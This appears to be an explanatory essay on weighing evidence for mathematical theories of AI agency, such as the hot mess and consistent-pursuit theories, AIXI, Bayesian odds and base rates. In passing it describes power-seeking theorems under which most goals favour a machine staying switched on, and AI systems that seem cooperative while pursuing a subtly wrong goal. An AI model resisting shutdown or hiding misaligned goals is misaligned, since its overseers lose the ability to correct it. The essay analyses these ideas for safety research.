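# How to test mathematical theories of artificial intelligence when evidence is scarce

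## What these theories claim and why they are hard to test

Mathematical theories of artificial intelligence use definitions and proofs to describe how an agent learns about its surroundings and chooses what to do. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Researchers use these theories to reason about AI systems that do not exist yet, especially about whether a system more capable than any person would do what its makers intended. Several of the theories contain no mathematical mistakes and fit everything observed so far, but they make different predictions about systems that nobody has built or examined, so it is hard to find out which is right.

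### Two theories of consistency

One such disagreement is about how an AI system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable. According to the consistent-pursuit theory, more capable systems act more as if they were pursuing a single goal. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this theory for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. It reports that larger models contradicted themselves less often when asked to choose between pairs of described outcomes.

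Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, which is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour tends to look like the pursuit of one goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the failures of language models. It reports that failures become less consistent as models reason for longer, but that results for larger models are mixed.

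The difference matters for safety because a system that consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with human interests. An inconsistent system's failures would be more like industrial accidents, and Sohl-Dickstein expects the system's faults to be obvious at every stage of development.

Supporters of both theories can accept most of the existing evidence. Larger models make fewer mistakes, many of their remaining mistakes are erratic, and people undermine their own plans. A supporter of the hot mess theory takes the erratic mistakes as typical of complex systems, which are hard to hold to one purpose, while a supporter of consistent pursuit can take them as a passing stage. One commenter on the forum page for Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, argued that less coherent systems will struggle to compete in the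 market, and possibly in training. The commenter also denied that most work on AI risk assumes machines more coherent than people, so a person can worry about AI without holding the consistent-pursuit theory. Sohl-Dickstein allows that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. Coherence could then fall as intelligence increases up to some level, and rise beyond it.

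### Other theories in the dispute

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program can express. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. The agent drops the programs that conflict with its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining ones. No computer can carry out this calculation. The forum writer mattmacdermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, describes AIXI as an uncomputable black box outside its environment.

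Expected utility theory concerns preferences. Mazeika and colleagues set out its usual starting conditions. Under completeness, an agent faced with any two outcomes either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Under transitivity, an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. An observer can then describe the preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives a higher number to a preferred outcome. For a gamble L over outcomes o, the theory adds a further condition:

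U(L) = E[U(o)]

The utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent gives three outcomes the utilities 10, 4 and 0, an even chance of the first or the third has a utility of 5, so the agent prefers that gamble to getting the second for certain. A comment under *We are confused about agency* calls expected utility maximisation the current paradigm for thinking about agents, though one with anomalies and limitations.

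Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems on power-seeking that concern large collections of goals. In a toy case, a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between two others. In four of the six possible rankings of these three outcomes, the best outcome requires the machine to stay on. The theorems extend this sort of counting to richer environments with suitable symmetries. They do not cover how a real system comes to have its goals, and developers do not choose goals at random.

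Decision theories are rules for turning beliefs and preferences into a choice. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, while one that follows evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence for. Under other proposals, the agent considers the logical consequences of its way of deciding, including consequences for anyone who has worked out in advance what it will do. These rules recommend the same act in most everyday choices, but different acts in special cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction.

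### Descriptive and normative theories

A descriptive theory is about how agents behave, while a normative theory is about how a rational agent ought to choose or infer. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* applies this distinction to agent foundations, the mainly mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, for the sake of AI safety. In a comment there, the author compares building a perfect chess algorithm with summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules.

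What counts as an error depends on the type of theory. The hot mess theory is descriptive, so it is wrong if more intelligent agents turn out to be more coherent. Evidential decision theory is normative, so it could be right even if many people choose differently, because they may be choosing badly. To refute it, a critic has to show that it contradicts itself or recommends an act that a rational agent would have good reason to refuse.

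The same mathematics can be used descriptively or normatively. An economist may use expected utility theory to predict what shoppers buy, while a philosopher uses it to judge whether their choices make sense. Shoppers' mistakes are evidence against the economist's predictions but not against the philosopher's standard. AIXI is a normative ideal, but the claim that advanced AI systems will come to resemble it is descriptive and needs separate evidence.

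Some researchers doubt that the normative work can get far by itself. The commenter DragonGod, replying to mattmacdermott, called it largely misguided and doubted that anyone can build many layers of abstraction where data are scarce. In the work's defense, mattmacdermott argues that an ideal agent may be much easier to understand than agents in practice, and may supply most of the insight.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

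Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far an observation should shift a person's confidence between theories. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two theories before the observation, and the posterior odds compare them after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

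*Bayes' rule, odds form* uses the example of a murder with three suspects. Before the police know the weapon, the probability of being the killer is 80% for Green, 8% for White and 4% for Mustard. They then learn that the killer used a wrench. If Green were the killer, the probability of his using a wrench would be 60%, compared with 90% for White and 30% for Mustard. A wrench is three times as probable if White is the killer as if Mustard is, so the odds of White against Mustard rise from 2:1 to 6:1. The odds of Green against White fall from 10:1 to about 6.7:1. Green remains the chief suspect because the wrench is too weak a clue to overcome the prior odds.

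Now suppose the police find a size 10 footprint, and all three suspects wear size 10. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, so the odds don't change. More size 10 footprints wouldn't change them either.

Much of the evidence about AI is like the footprint. For example, a chatbot asked the same hard question five times might give five different wrong answers. If this result is 90% probable for present-day models under both the consistent-pursuit theory and the hot mess theory, it does not help us choose between them, though it may still count heavily against a third theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Two theories can therefore both build up a long record of success without any change in the odds between them.

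Bits are a convenient unit for measuring evidence. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, and n bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power n. *Odds technical explanation* gives the example of a claim whose probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5. The odds go from 1:2 to 4:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 8, or 3 bits.

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the available evidence fits both it and an incompatible rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. We can infer from the total that the shopper didn't buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Underdetermination can be permanent, or it can be temporary, as it would be here if someone later looked in the bag. It may be temporary for the theories of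 consistency, since more capable systems will provide new observations. For rival decision theories, observing what agents do provides the wrong kind of evidence, however much of it there is.

### Ideals that no machine can reach

No one can build AIXI and observe it. Bayesian theory has the same difficulty, because only an agent that knew every logical truth could follow its rules exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports a reply that compares this ideal to those used in physics. A physicist may begin with a block sliding on a frictionless plane in a vacuum, then add friction step by step, justifying how it is added. The idealized model is useful because these corrections turn it into a model of real blocks.

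For AIXI, the corrections are still open problems, and *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* lists four. A real agent is part of the world, so it is less clear what its actions amount to. It has to model a world larger than itself with limited memory and time. It can change itself or create successors. It is also made of parts that might have their own aims. Until someone works out how these differences affect behaviour, a defender of AIXI can attribute any gap between the ideal and a real machine to the machine's limits.

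### Systems that do not exist yet

*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) lists assumptions of ordinary science and engineering that may fail for very powerful AI. One is that researchers have direct access to what they study, as a chemist does when probing a substance. Geologists and archaeologists often lack this access too, because they study past events. They can still examine the rocks and ruins those events left, but a future AI has left no such traces.

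Engineers usually make up for what they don't know by trial and error. Shimi's example is the Apollo programme, whose engineers tested parts until they stopped breaking. He argues that a failed trial of a sufficiently powerful AI system might allow no second attempt, which is a reason to work out the theory before the system exists. He also warns against forecasting from averages of present behaviour, because a powerful optimiser could cause outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely.

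Sohl-Dickstein starts from the same obstacle and recommends more measurement. He complains that writers on AI risk imagine one part of a system, such as its intelligence, suddenly becoming infinite and then reason in words about the consequences. He thinks researchers should look for something they can measure or prove today. Both positions leave a gap between the systems that have been measured and the systems in dispute. Newer models narrow this gap, but someone must still argue that a trend continues across what remains. The forum critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* attacks *The Hot Mess of AI* for extending trend lines from small models to superintelligence.

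### Bridge assumptions

To test a theorem about preferences on a chatbot, a researcher must add a bridge assumption, a claim that connects the objects in the mathematics to something measurable. If a prediction then fails, the error may be in the theory or in the bridge assumption.

Scientists test hypotheses in groups, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not which part. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made this point about physics in the early 20th century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth must be, which led to the discovery of Neptune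 in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and no one had a satisfactory explanation until Einstein developed general relativity.

The dispute over consistency turns on bridges of this kind. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into a systematic part and a scattered part:

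error = bias² + variance

The "Hot Mess" paper defines error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. The score is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, and gets closer to 1 the more its wrong answers scatter. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this differs from incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would score almost 1 while making hardly any errors, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The "Hot Mess" paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

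Mazeika and colleagues also rely on a bridging assumption, that a model's reply of "A" or "B" to a question about two outcomes expresses a preference. A supporter of the hot mess theory can accept every figure they report and still doubt that such replies show what a model would pursue when it acts. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could rank described outcomes consistently and also fail in a different way each time it attempts a hard task.

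Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is weakened by doubt about whether a measurement tracks the property in dispute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a result has a probability of 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B if the measurement does track that property. If it tracks something else, the result has a probability of 0.5 under both theories and favors neither.

| Confidence in the bridge | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
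|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Even a careful experiment is weak evidence about a theory if the assumptions connecting them are poorly supported. Quine held that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by making drastic enough changes to other beliefs. He also thought most such changes absurd, and expected people to prefer the smallest one that works. Proposing an extra planet, Vulcan, was a small change that protected Newton's theory until astronomers looked for the planet and failed to find it.

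### Theories that fit any result

A free parameter is a quantity that a theory leaves open and that its user can set after seeing the data. For example, expected utility theory fits every possible sequence of acts if an observer may choose any utility function afterwards, because the observer can assign the highest utility to whatever the agent did. The theory rules out some sequences once the observer fixes the utilities beforehand or requires them to stay the same from one choice to the next.

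The hot mess theory also leaves a quantity open, namely how fast coherence falls as capability grows. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability times the fraction that it applies coherently. If total capability grows fourfold and the coherent fraction halves, the agent becomes twice as effective. If total capability only doubles and the fraction falls to a quarter of what it was, the agent becomes half as effective. The theory is compatible with both outcomes, so even if it is true, it does not settle how dangerous future systems will be. Sohl-Dickstein thinks experiments can settle which outcome occurs by measuring effective capability directly.

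Under Bayes' rule, a theory that spreads its probability over many results gains less support when one of them occurs than a theory that firmly predicted it. Suppose consistency may rise, fall or stay level as models grow. A firm theory gives a rise a probability of 0.8 and the other results 0.1 each, while a flexible theory gives each result one third. If consistency rises, the likelihood ratio favours the firm theory by 2.4 to 1. If it falls or stays level, the ratio favours the flexible theory by about 3.3 to 1. If two theories both give each result one third, the ratio between them is 1 whatever happens.

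In *Why I am not a Bayesian*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (1996) objects that a method built on personal degrees of belief cannot properly explain why scientists look down on theories patched up to fit the data. The Bayesian penalty for flexibility does depend on assigning probabilities before seeing the result, since a person who assigns them afterward can make any theory seem to have firmly predicted it.

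### Evidence that came before the theory

Glymour also raised the problem of old evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If scientists already know evidence E for certain, then P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, so updating on E leaves the probability of hypothesis H the same. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells describes the apparent consequence that known evidence cannot support a newly invented theory. Yet physicists count the orbit of Mercury as strong support for general relativity, although astronomers had measured the anomaly in that orbit long before Einstein explained it.

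Bayesians disagree about the answer. Jefferys argues in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. Another reply, named after the philosopher Daniel Garber, is that the new evidence is the discovery that the theory implies the old fact. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that this approach cannot work and that an ordinary Bayesian solution is available. In practice, a researcher can ask how probable the theory would have made the fact for someone who did not yet know it.

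Judged by that question, the case of Mercury still counts as evidence, but facts count for less when an author shaped a theory around them, because the theory was bound to fit. Sohl-Dickstein partly drew the hot mess theory from watching people defeat their own purposes and language models fail erratically. Those observations gave him a reason to propose the theory, but he cannot use them again as an independent test. Experiments done after the essay provide a better test.

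### Falsifiability and degrees of evidence

Karl Popper, a 20th-century philosopher of science, held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove it wrong. The claim that all highly intelligent machines are erratic is falsifiable because a single highly intelligent machine that was steady would refute it, though no number of erratic ones could prove it. Popper also denied that observations support theories inductively. *Bayesianism II* (Easwaran, 2011) discusses an argument to that effect by Popper and David Miller as an apparently serious problem for Bayesian accounts of confirmation.

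The demand that a theory be falsifiable is hard to apply strictly here. The hot mess theory describes what tends to happen, so a single machine that behaves consistently would not refute it. Decision theories do not predict behaviour. Duhem also pointed out that an observation counts against a whole group of assumptions at once.

Bayesians reply that evidence comes in degrees, and that refutation is the extreme case. If a theory gives zero probability to an observation that then occurs, the odds on the theory fall to zero. If the likelihood ratio is 1/8, the odds fall to an eighth of what they were, a loss of 3 bits. Evidence can count against a claim about tendencies in this way, a little at a time. Sohl-Dickstein says that believers in the hot mess theory should worry if intelligence and coherence start to increase together. Bayesians disagree about how to measure the strength of support.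 According to Easwaran, the competing measures agree on whether an observation supports a theory but can differ drastically on how important it is compared with other evidence.

Neither approach deals with a theory that nobody has thought of yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to keep the odds between the existing theories when a new one appears and add a term for the new one. For example, a person who considers only two theories, at odds of 1:2, and then learns of a third would change the odds to 1:2:x. If x is 3, the probability of the first theory drops from one third to one sixth without any new observation.

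## How many wrong theories there are for each right one

Most possible rivals to any theory have never been written down, and the more of them there are, the more evidence we need before we should believe the theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, calculated how much evidence is needed in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007).

Yudkowsky's essay begins with the eclipse expeditions of 1919, which tested Einstein's general theory of relativity. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations did not match the theory. Einstein reportedly answered that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. A commenter on the essay says no contemporary source records the remark. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could be entitled to so much confidence before the test.

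### A hundred million candidates

Suppose there are 100 million possible theories, exactly one is right, and all of them start with the same probability. The prior odds on the right one are 1 to 99,999,999. Each bit of evidence for it doubles those odds. Since 2²⁶ is about 67 million and 2²⁷ is about 134 million, the right theory passes even odds at the 27th bit, when its probability reaches 57%.

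Weaker evidence doesn't rule out enough wrong theories. Suppose the right theory is certain to pass a test, and each wrong theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Passing then provides about 20 bits of evidence. If there are about a hundred million wrong theories for each right one, about a hundred wrong theories will pass by luck, so a theory that passes has only about a 1% probability of being right.

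| Bits of evidence | Wrong theories expected to pass | Probability of the right theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97,656 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 95 | 1% |
| 27 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 34 | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Giving every theory the same starting probability is a simplification. Under a weighting like AIXI's, a simple theory needs fewer bits of evidence than a complicated one. A commenter also objected that general relativity never had millions of serious rivals, because a few reasonable requirements leave almost no choice about its equations. Yudkowsky answered that this doesn't contradict him, because if observations support the requirements, the 27 bits came from those observations.

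### Finding a theory and confirming it

In *Faster Than Science* (2008), Yudkowsky claims that it takes more evidence to find a hypothesis worth testing than to confirm it. His example is the set of about 4 billion equations that fit into 32 bits. Raising one of them to a probability of 10% takes about 29 bits of evidence. Raising it from 10% to 90% changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 81, or a little over 6 bits.

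A scientist may gather most of those 29 bits without noticing, through years of reading and observation that eventually suggest an equation. Yudkowsky complains that the scientific method has rules for testing hypotheses but none for finding them. Under those rules, hypotheses produced by a robot with a Ouija board would count as good science if they kept passing their tests, although a Bayesian would have given them almost no chance of passing.

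He defends Einstein in the same way. Suppose general relativity needs 29.3 bits of evidence to reach even odds. With 29.5 bits, Einstein should have been only slightly more than half sure. But a person who has enough evidence to pick out the right equations probably has more than just enough, and with 36 bits Einstein should have been 99% sure.

This argument assumes that evidence strong enough to suggest the right theory does not also suggest several others. JoshuaZ, commenting in a forum discussion opened by MinibearRex (2011), argues that this is true of some discoveries but not others. Kepler could see almost at once that ellipses fitted the orbits of the planets. But the chemists who first proposed that burning releases a substance, phlogiston, could not easily tell whether they were right, because a candle in a closed vessel goes out whether burning releases something into the air or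 takes something from it. Deciding between the two ideas took careful weighing of solids and gases. JoshuaZ expects the explanation of dark matter to emerge just as gradually, as physicists eliminate one hypothesis after another.

A theorist can therefore rule out nearly all the wrong theories and still probably choose a wrong one. Narrowing 100 million candidates to four takes nearly 25 bits of evidence, but leaves each of the four with a probability of only 25%. According to a commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (2021), Einstein reasoned his way to a small set of theories and needed the observed orbit of Mercury to choose among them. The commenter adds that physicists start with a lot of data, since anyone can reject a theory of gravity in which objects fall away from each other, while AI safety researchers start with less.

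### Lucky guesses

Commenters on *Einstein's Arrogance* credit another objection to the economist Robin Hanson. Most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong. Einstein might have been one of the few who got lucky, so his being right does not show that he had good reason to be confident.

Luck alone is a poor explanation for finding the right theory when there are very many candidates. If a million theorists each picked one of 100 million theories at random, the chance that any of them was right would be about 1%. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to another commenter, writing that people do propose complex theories that are wrong, but not quintillions for each right one. Even if there are ten wrong theories for each right one, the people who guessed right must have had a great deal of evidence.

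That reply does not fully answer Hanson, because the 100 million are theories that someone could propose, and his point is about the theories people do propose. If ten proposals are wrong for each one that is right, theorists as a group have improved the odds from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, which takes about 23 bits. But the odds against any one of their theories are still 10 to 1. A theorist who is sure of being right needs a reason to think their theory differs from the ten wrong ones, whose inventors may have been just as sure.

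The same calculation shows how easy it is to count evidence twice. The theorists used their 23 bits to produce the proposals, so the success rate of proposed theories already reflects that evidence. Someone who starts from that rate and then adds the observations that led a theorist to the idea is using them again.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he chose Einstein because Einstein had already been "lucky" once, with special relativity. A past success can be strong evidence about a theorist. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one theorist in 20 is right half the time and the others are right once in a hundred attempts. A new theory from a theorist with no record then has about a 3% chance of being right. If the theorist was right in their only earlier attempt, they are probably one of the good ones, and the chance rises to about 37%. For theories about highly capable AI, such a record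 has to come from other subjects or from weaker systems, and skill there may not carry over.

### The share of positive findings that are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for judging a result from the outside, when all that a reader knows is what kind of field it came from. He wrote it for medical research, where a hypothesis might be that a certain gene affects a certain disease:

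PPV = (1 − β)R / (R + α − βR)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive findings that are true. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. α is the probability that a test gives a positive result when the hypothesis is false, and β is the probability that it misses a true hypothesis. The test's power, 1 − β, is the probability that it detects a true hypothesis.

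Suppose a field tests 100 false hypotheses for each true one, so R is 0.01. The power is 0.8, and α is 0.05, the usual threshold in medicine. On average, the true hypothesis produces 0.8 positive results and the 100 false ones produce 5. True positives are therefore 0.8 out of 5.8 positive results, or 14%.

This is Bayes' rule applied to a whole field. R is the prior odds, and (1 − β)/α is the likelihood ratio, which is 16 here, or 4 bits of evidence. Overcoming prior odds of 100 to 1 against takes more than 6 bits.

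For a theory of intelligence, α is the probability that a prediction comes true even though the theory is wrong. It could be much higher than 0.05, because people build their theories to fit the systems they can already see. If α is 0.5 and the power is still 0.8, a successful prediction raises the probability that the theory is right from 1% to only 1.6%, and it takes ten independent successes to make the theory more likely right than wrong.

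Ioannidis also allows for bias, meaning faults in design, analysis or reporting that turn negative results into positive ones. If this happens to a tenth of the results that should have been negative, the share in the example falls from 14% to 5%. He expects more bias where researchers have more freedom to choose definitions and methods of analysis, and he mentions the AI methods of the time as an example of methods that were still experimental. Researchers who measure an AI system's coherence have similar freedom, because they have not settled what coherence means.

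Statisticians disagree about how pessimistic the formula should make us. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) accepts that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but objects that the proof is partly circular because the model makes every study weak evidence. *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (Ioannidis, 2007) answers that the equations accept any value of α, and that the original paper's examples give findings anywhere from a 0.1% to an 85% probability of being true. Both sides can agree that a strong result deserves more weight than one that barely passes. Stating the likelihood ratio preserves this difference, which is lost when a researcher reports only that a theory passed.

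### Independent tests and shared errors

In the example, passing a second independent test with the same power and α multiplies the odds by 16 again, raising the probability from 14% to 72%. Passing a third raises it to 98%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree with Ioannidis about single findings but show that replication makes a positive finding more likely to be true. They also cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

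The improvement depends on the two tests making different errors. If the second test repeats every error of the first, it removes none of the wrong hypotheses that passed the first, and the probability stays at 14%. The table starts with one true hypothesis and 100 false ones and shows how many pass on average.

| Tests passed | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
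| One test | 0.80 | 5.00 | 14% |
| Two independent tests | 0.64 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Two tests, with one false positive in five due to a shared flaw | 0.64 | 1.20 | 35% |
| Two tests, the second repeating the first one's results | 0.80 | 5.00 | 14% |

Even a modest overlap between two tests' flaws makes the second test much less informative. If one false positive in five comes from a flaw that both tests share, the second test raises the probability that the theory is right to 35%, less than halfway to what an independent test would give.

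Experiments on AI systems can easily share flaws because they often rely on the same bridge assumption. For example, if a model's stated choices do not reveal what it would pursue when it acts, two laboratories that rely on such choices will be wrong for the same reason. A study of what models do when left to carry out a task could also have flaws, but they would probably be different.

It also matters whether anyone reports the failures. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. A positive result from one team raises the probability that a variant affects the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run similar studies and we hear only that at least one had a positive result, the probability rises only to 1.5 in 10,000, because with ten attempts somebody is quite likely to get a positive result by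 chance.

### Choosing a value for R

In the schizophrenia example, Ioannidis could estimate R because geneticists knew roughly how heritable the disease is. No dataset gives R for theories of intelligence. Nobody has a full list of proposed theories or an agreed way to count them, since a theory with an adjustable part could count as one theory or as thousands. Researchers also can't yet tell which of the disputed theories are right, so they can't calculate the proportion. Ioannidis accepts that estimates of R are considerably subjective but thinks they are still useful. He suggests looking at the wider field and its neighbours.

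People disagree about which fields are most similar to theories of intelligence. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares his subject to computer science, where Alan Turing worked out what computers can compute without doing experiments. An anonymous commenter objected that computation may be unusual among intuitive ideas in having a neat mathematical form. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that agents might be more like complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to simulate or observe the rest. A third, Nate Showell, compared the subject to string theory because both study things that are out of reach of experiment. Altair rejected this comparison, saying that he is trying to build a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

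The choice of reference class can matter more than the experiment. Suppose a theory passes one test with a likelihood ratio of 16. If its class has three wrong theories for each right one, its probability rises to 84%. With 30 wrong theories for each right one, it rises to 35%, and with 1,000, to 1.6%. Two people could accept the same result and calculate correctly, yet reach very different probabilities because they chose different reference classes.

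Someone unsure which class is the right one can average over them. A person who gives a 10% chance to the most favourable of these three classes and a 90% chance to the least favourable should start with a probability of about 2.6%, compared with 0.1% for someone certain of the least favourable. A critic therefore needs to be very sure of having chosen the right comparison to dismiss mathematical theories of intelligence because of their base rate. Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the anonymous critic quotes, has changed his mind about which comparison is right. He once argued that people who study happiness or start-ups make progress through experiment, and might waste years on elegant equations. In the same thread, he says he now thinks we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

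R also depends on what counts as right. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the formula treats every hypothesis as simply true or false. By a strict standard, even general relativity is probably wrong, since physicists expect it to fail where quantum effects become important. By contrast, a commenter on *What just happened?* (2026), an essay about the history of AI safety research, defends Aristotle's physics as roughly correct for objects moving through air or water. If a theory of agents only has to be a good approximation for some systems, R may be fairly high. But the approximation then has to hold for the systems people are worried about, and a test on other systems may not show whether it does.

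### When every candidate is wrong

All these calculations assume that the list includes a right theory. If it doesn't, R is zero, and so is the share of positive findings that are true, no matter how many tests the theories pass. Ioannidis calls a field like this a null field. He imagines researchers who report that 60 nutrients affect the risk of a certain tumour, when none of them does. The reported effects would then measure only how biased the research was.

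We can't tell from the 27-bit calculation whether all 100 million candidates are wrong. If they are, there is still about an even chance that at least one will pass a 27-bit test and look just like a discovery.

Comparing theories with each other does not solve the problem, because one will usually fit better than the others even if all of them are wrong. Suppose theory A gives an observation a probability of 0.4 and theory B gives it 0.05. Someone who considered only these two theories, and began with equal confidence in each, would now give A a probability of 89%. Suppose they had instead reserved half of the initial probability for theories nobody has thought of, split the rest equally between A and B, and guessed that the unknown theories would give the observation a probability of 0.3. They would now give A only 38%, although the likelihood ratio between A and B is 8 in both cases.

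The guess of 0.3 is the weak point, since nobody can calculate what an unknown theory predicts. But leaving out the unknown theories gives them a probability of zero, which is much less reasonable. The consistent-pursuit theory and the hot mess theory could both be wrong if, for example, coherence depends mainly on how developers train a system and hardly on its capability. Even then, experiments on any one series of models might favour one of the two. Inventing more theories would help only if some of them had a fair chance of being right, and AI systems that write research papers could add theories faster than anyone can test them.

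### Forgotten failures

People tend to overestimate the success rate of mathematical theories because they remember the successes. Far more people have heard of general relativity than of William Thomson's 1867 theory that atoms are vortices in the ether, a substance that physicists then believed filled all of space. Physicists worked on this elegant idea for more than twenty years before most gave it up.

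Suppose that 20 theories out of 1,000 succeed, and that histories of the subject describe 18 of the successes and 10 of the failures. A reader of those histories would conclude that 64% of such theories succeed, when the true figure is 2%. The anonymous critic of *Agent foundations* complains that in mathematics we hear about the abstract ideas that proved useful but not about the great majority that didn't. The same complaint applies to an argument under *What just happened?*. Someone doubted that intelligence is simple enough for theories like those of physics, and was asked in reply whether anyone before Newton, Darwin or Turing would have expected such simple theories in their subjects. These examples show that a messy subject can have a simple theory, but because they are all successes, they can't show how often that happens.

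The commenter aysja replied to the critic that most experiments fail too, and nobody thinks this discredits experimental science. Aysja also argued that a success rate doesn't measure how much the successes are worth. Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory and the Turing machine came from thought and mathematics, and aysja credits ideas of this kind with a very large share of all scientific progress. If you invest one unit in each project, a hundred projects that produce one success worth 500 between them return more than a hundred that produce 50 successes worth 1.5 each.

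The critic answered that failed experiments are part of how science should work, because researchers learn from them which ideas to drop. A mathematician who never compares a theory with observations can keep proving theorems about it indefinitely without learning that it applies to nothing. Altair replied that this exaggerates his position. He often worries whether his assumptions match reality, and he plans to apply his theory once it makes strong claims, but after more than three years of work he still has no such claim to check.

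Aysja's argument is a good reason to fund research with a low success rate, but it does not make any particular theory more probable. If one theory in a hundred is right, each starts with a probability of 1%, however valuable the right one would be. The calculation of value also assumes that someone will eventually be able to tell which theory is right. If no test can do that, an engineer who has to rely on one of the hundred has a 99% chance of choosing a wrong one, and may build something dangerous as a result.

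## What mathematical proof can and cannot rule out

A mathematical proof shows that if certain assumptions are true, a conclusion is true as well. It doesn't establish whether those assumptions are true of any real system. As Altair notes, axioms and theorems can be valid mathematics without reflecting anything in reality. Computers can now catch some mistakes in proofs, but even a proof without mistakes has this limit.

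We can also use a proof to detect false assumptions. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. A triangle on the Earth with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. This shows that the Earth's surface isn't flat, but it doesn't refute the theorem. In the same way, if an AI system behaves differently from what a theorem predicts, at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false for that system.

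### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the total weight behind a series of observations as

ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here a is the agent's actions, e is the observations and rewards that follow them, and |p| is the length of program p in bits. The sum covers every program that would output e in response to a. AIXI then follows this rule:

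next action = the x that maximises V(h, x)

The history h is everything that has happened so far. V(h, x) is AIXI's expected future reward if it does x now and makes the best choices afterwards. This expectation uses ξ for the probabilities and gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so its probability is 80%. If the shorter program is true, pressing the left button earns a reward of 1 and pressing the right button earns nothing. If the longer one is true, the rewards are swapped. AIXI presses the left button, because it expects 0.8 from the left and 0.2 from the right.

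But the length of a program depends on the language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On another machine, the first program might take 12 bits and the second 10, and AIXI would press the right button.

### When the choice of machine matters

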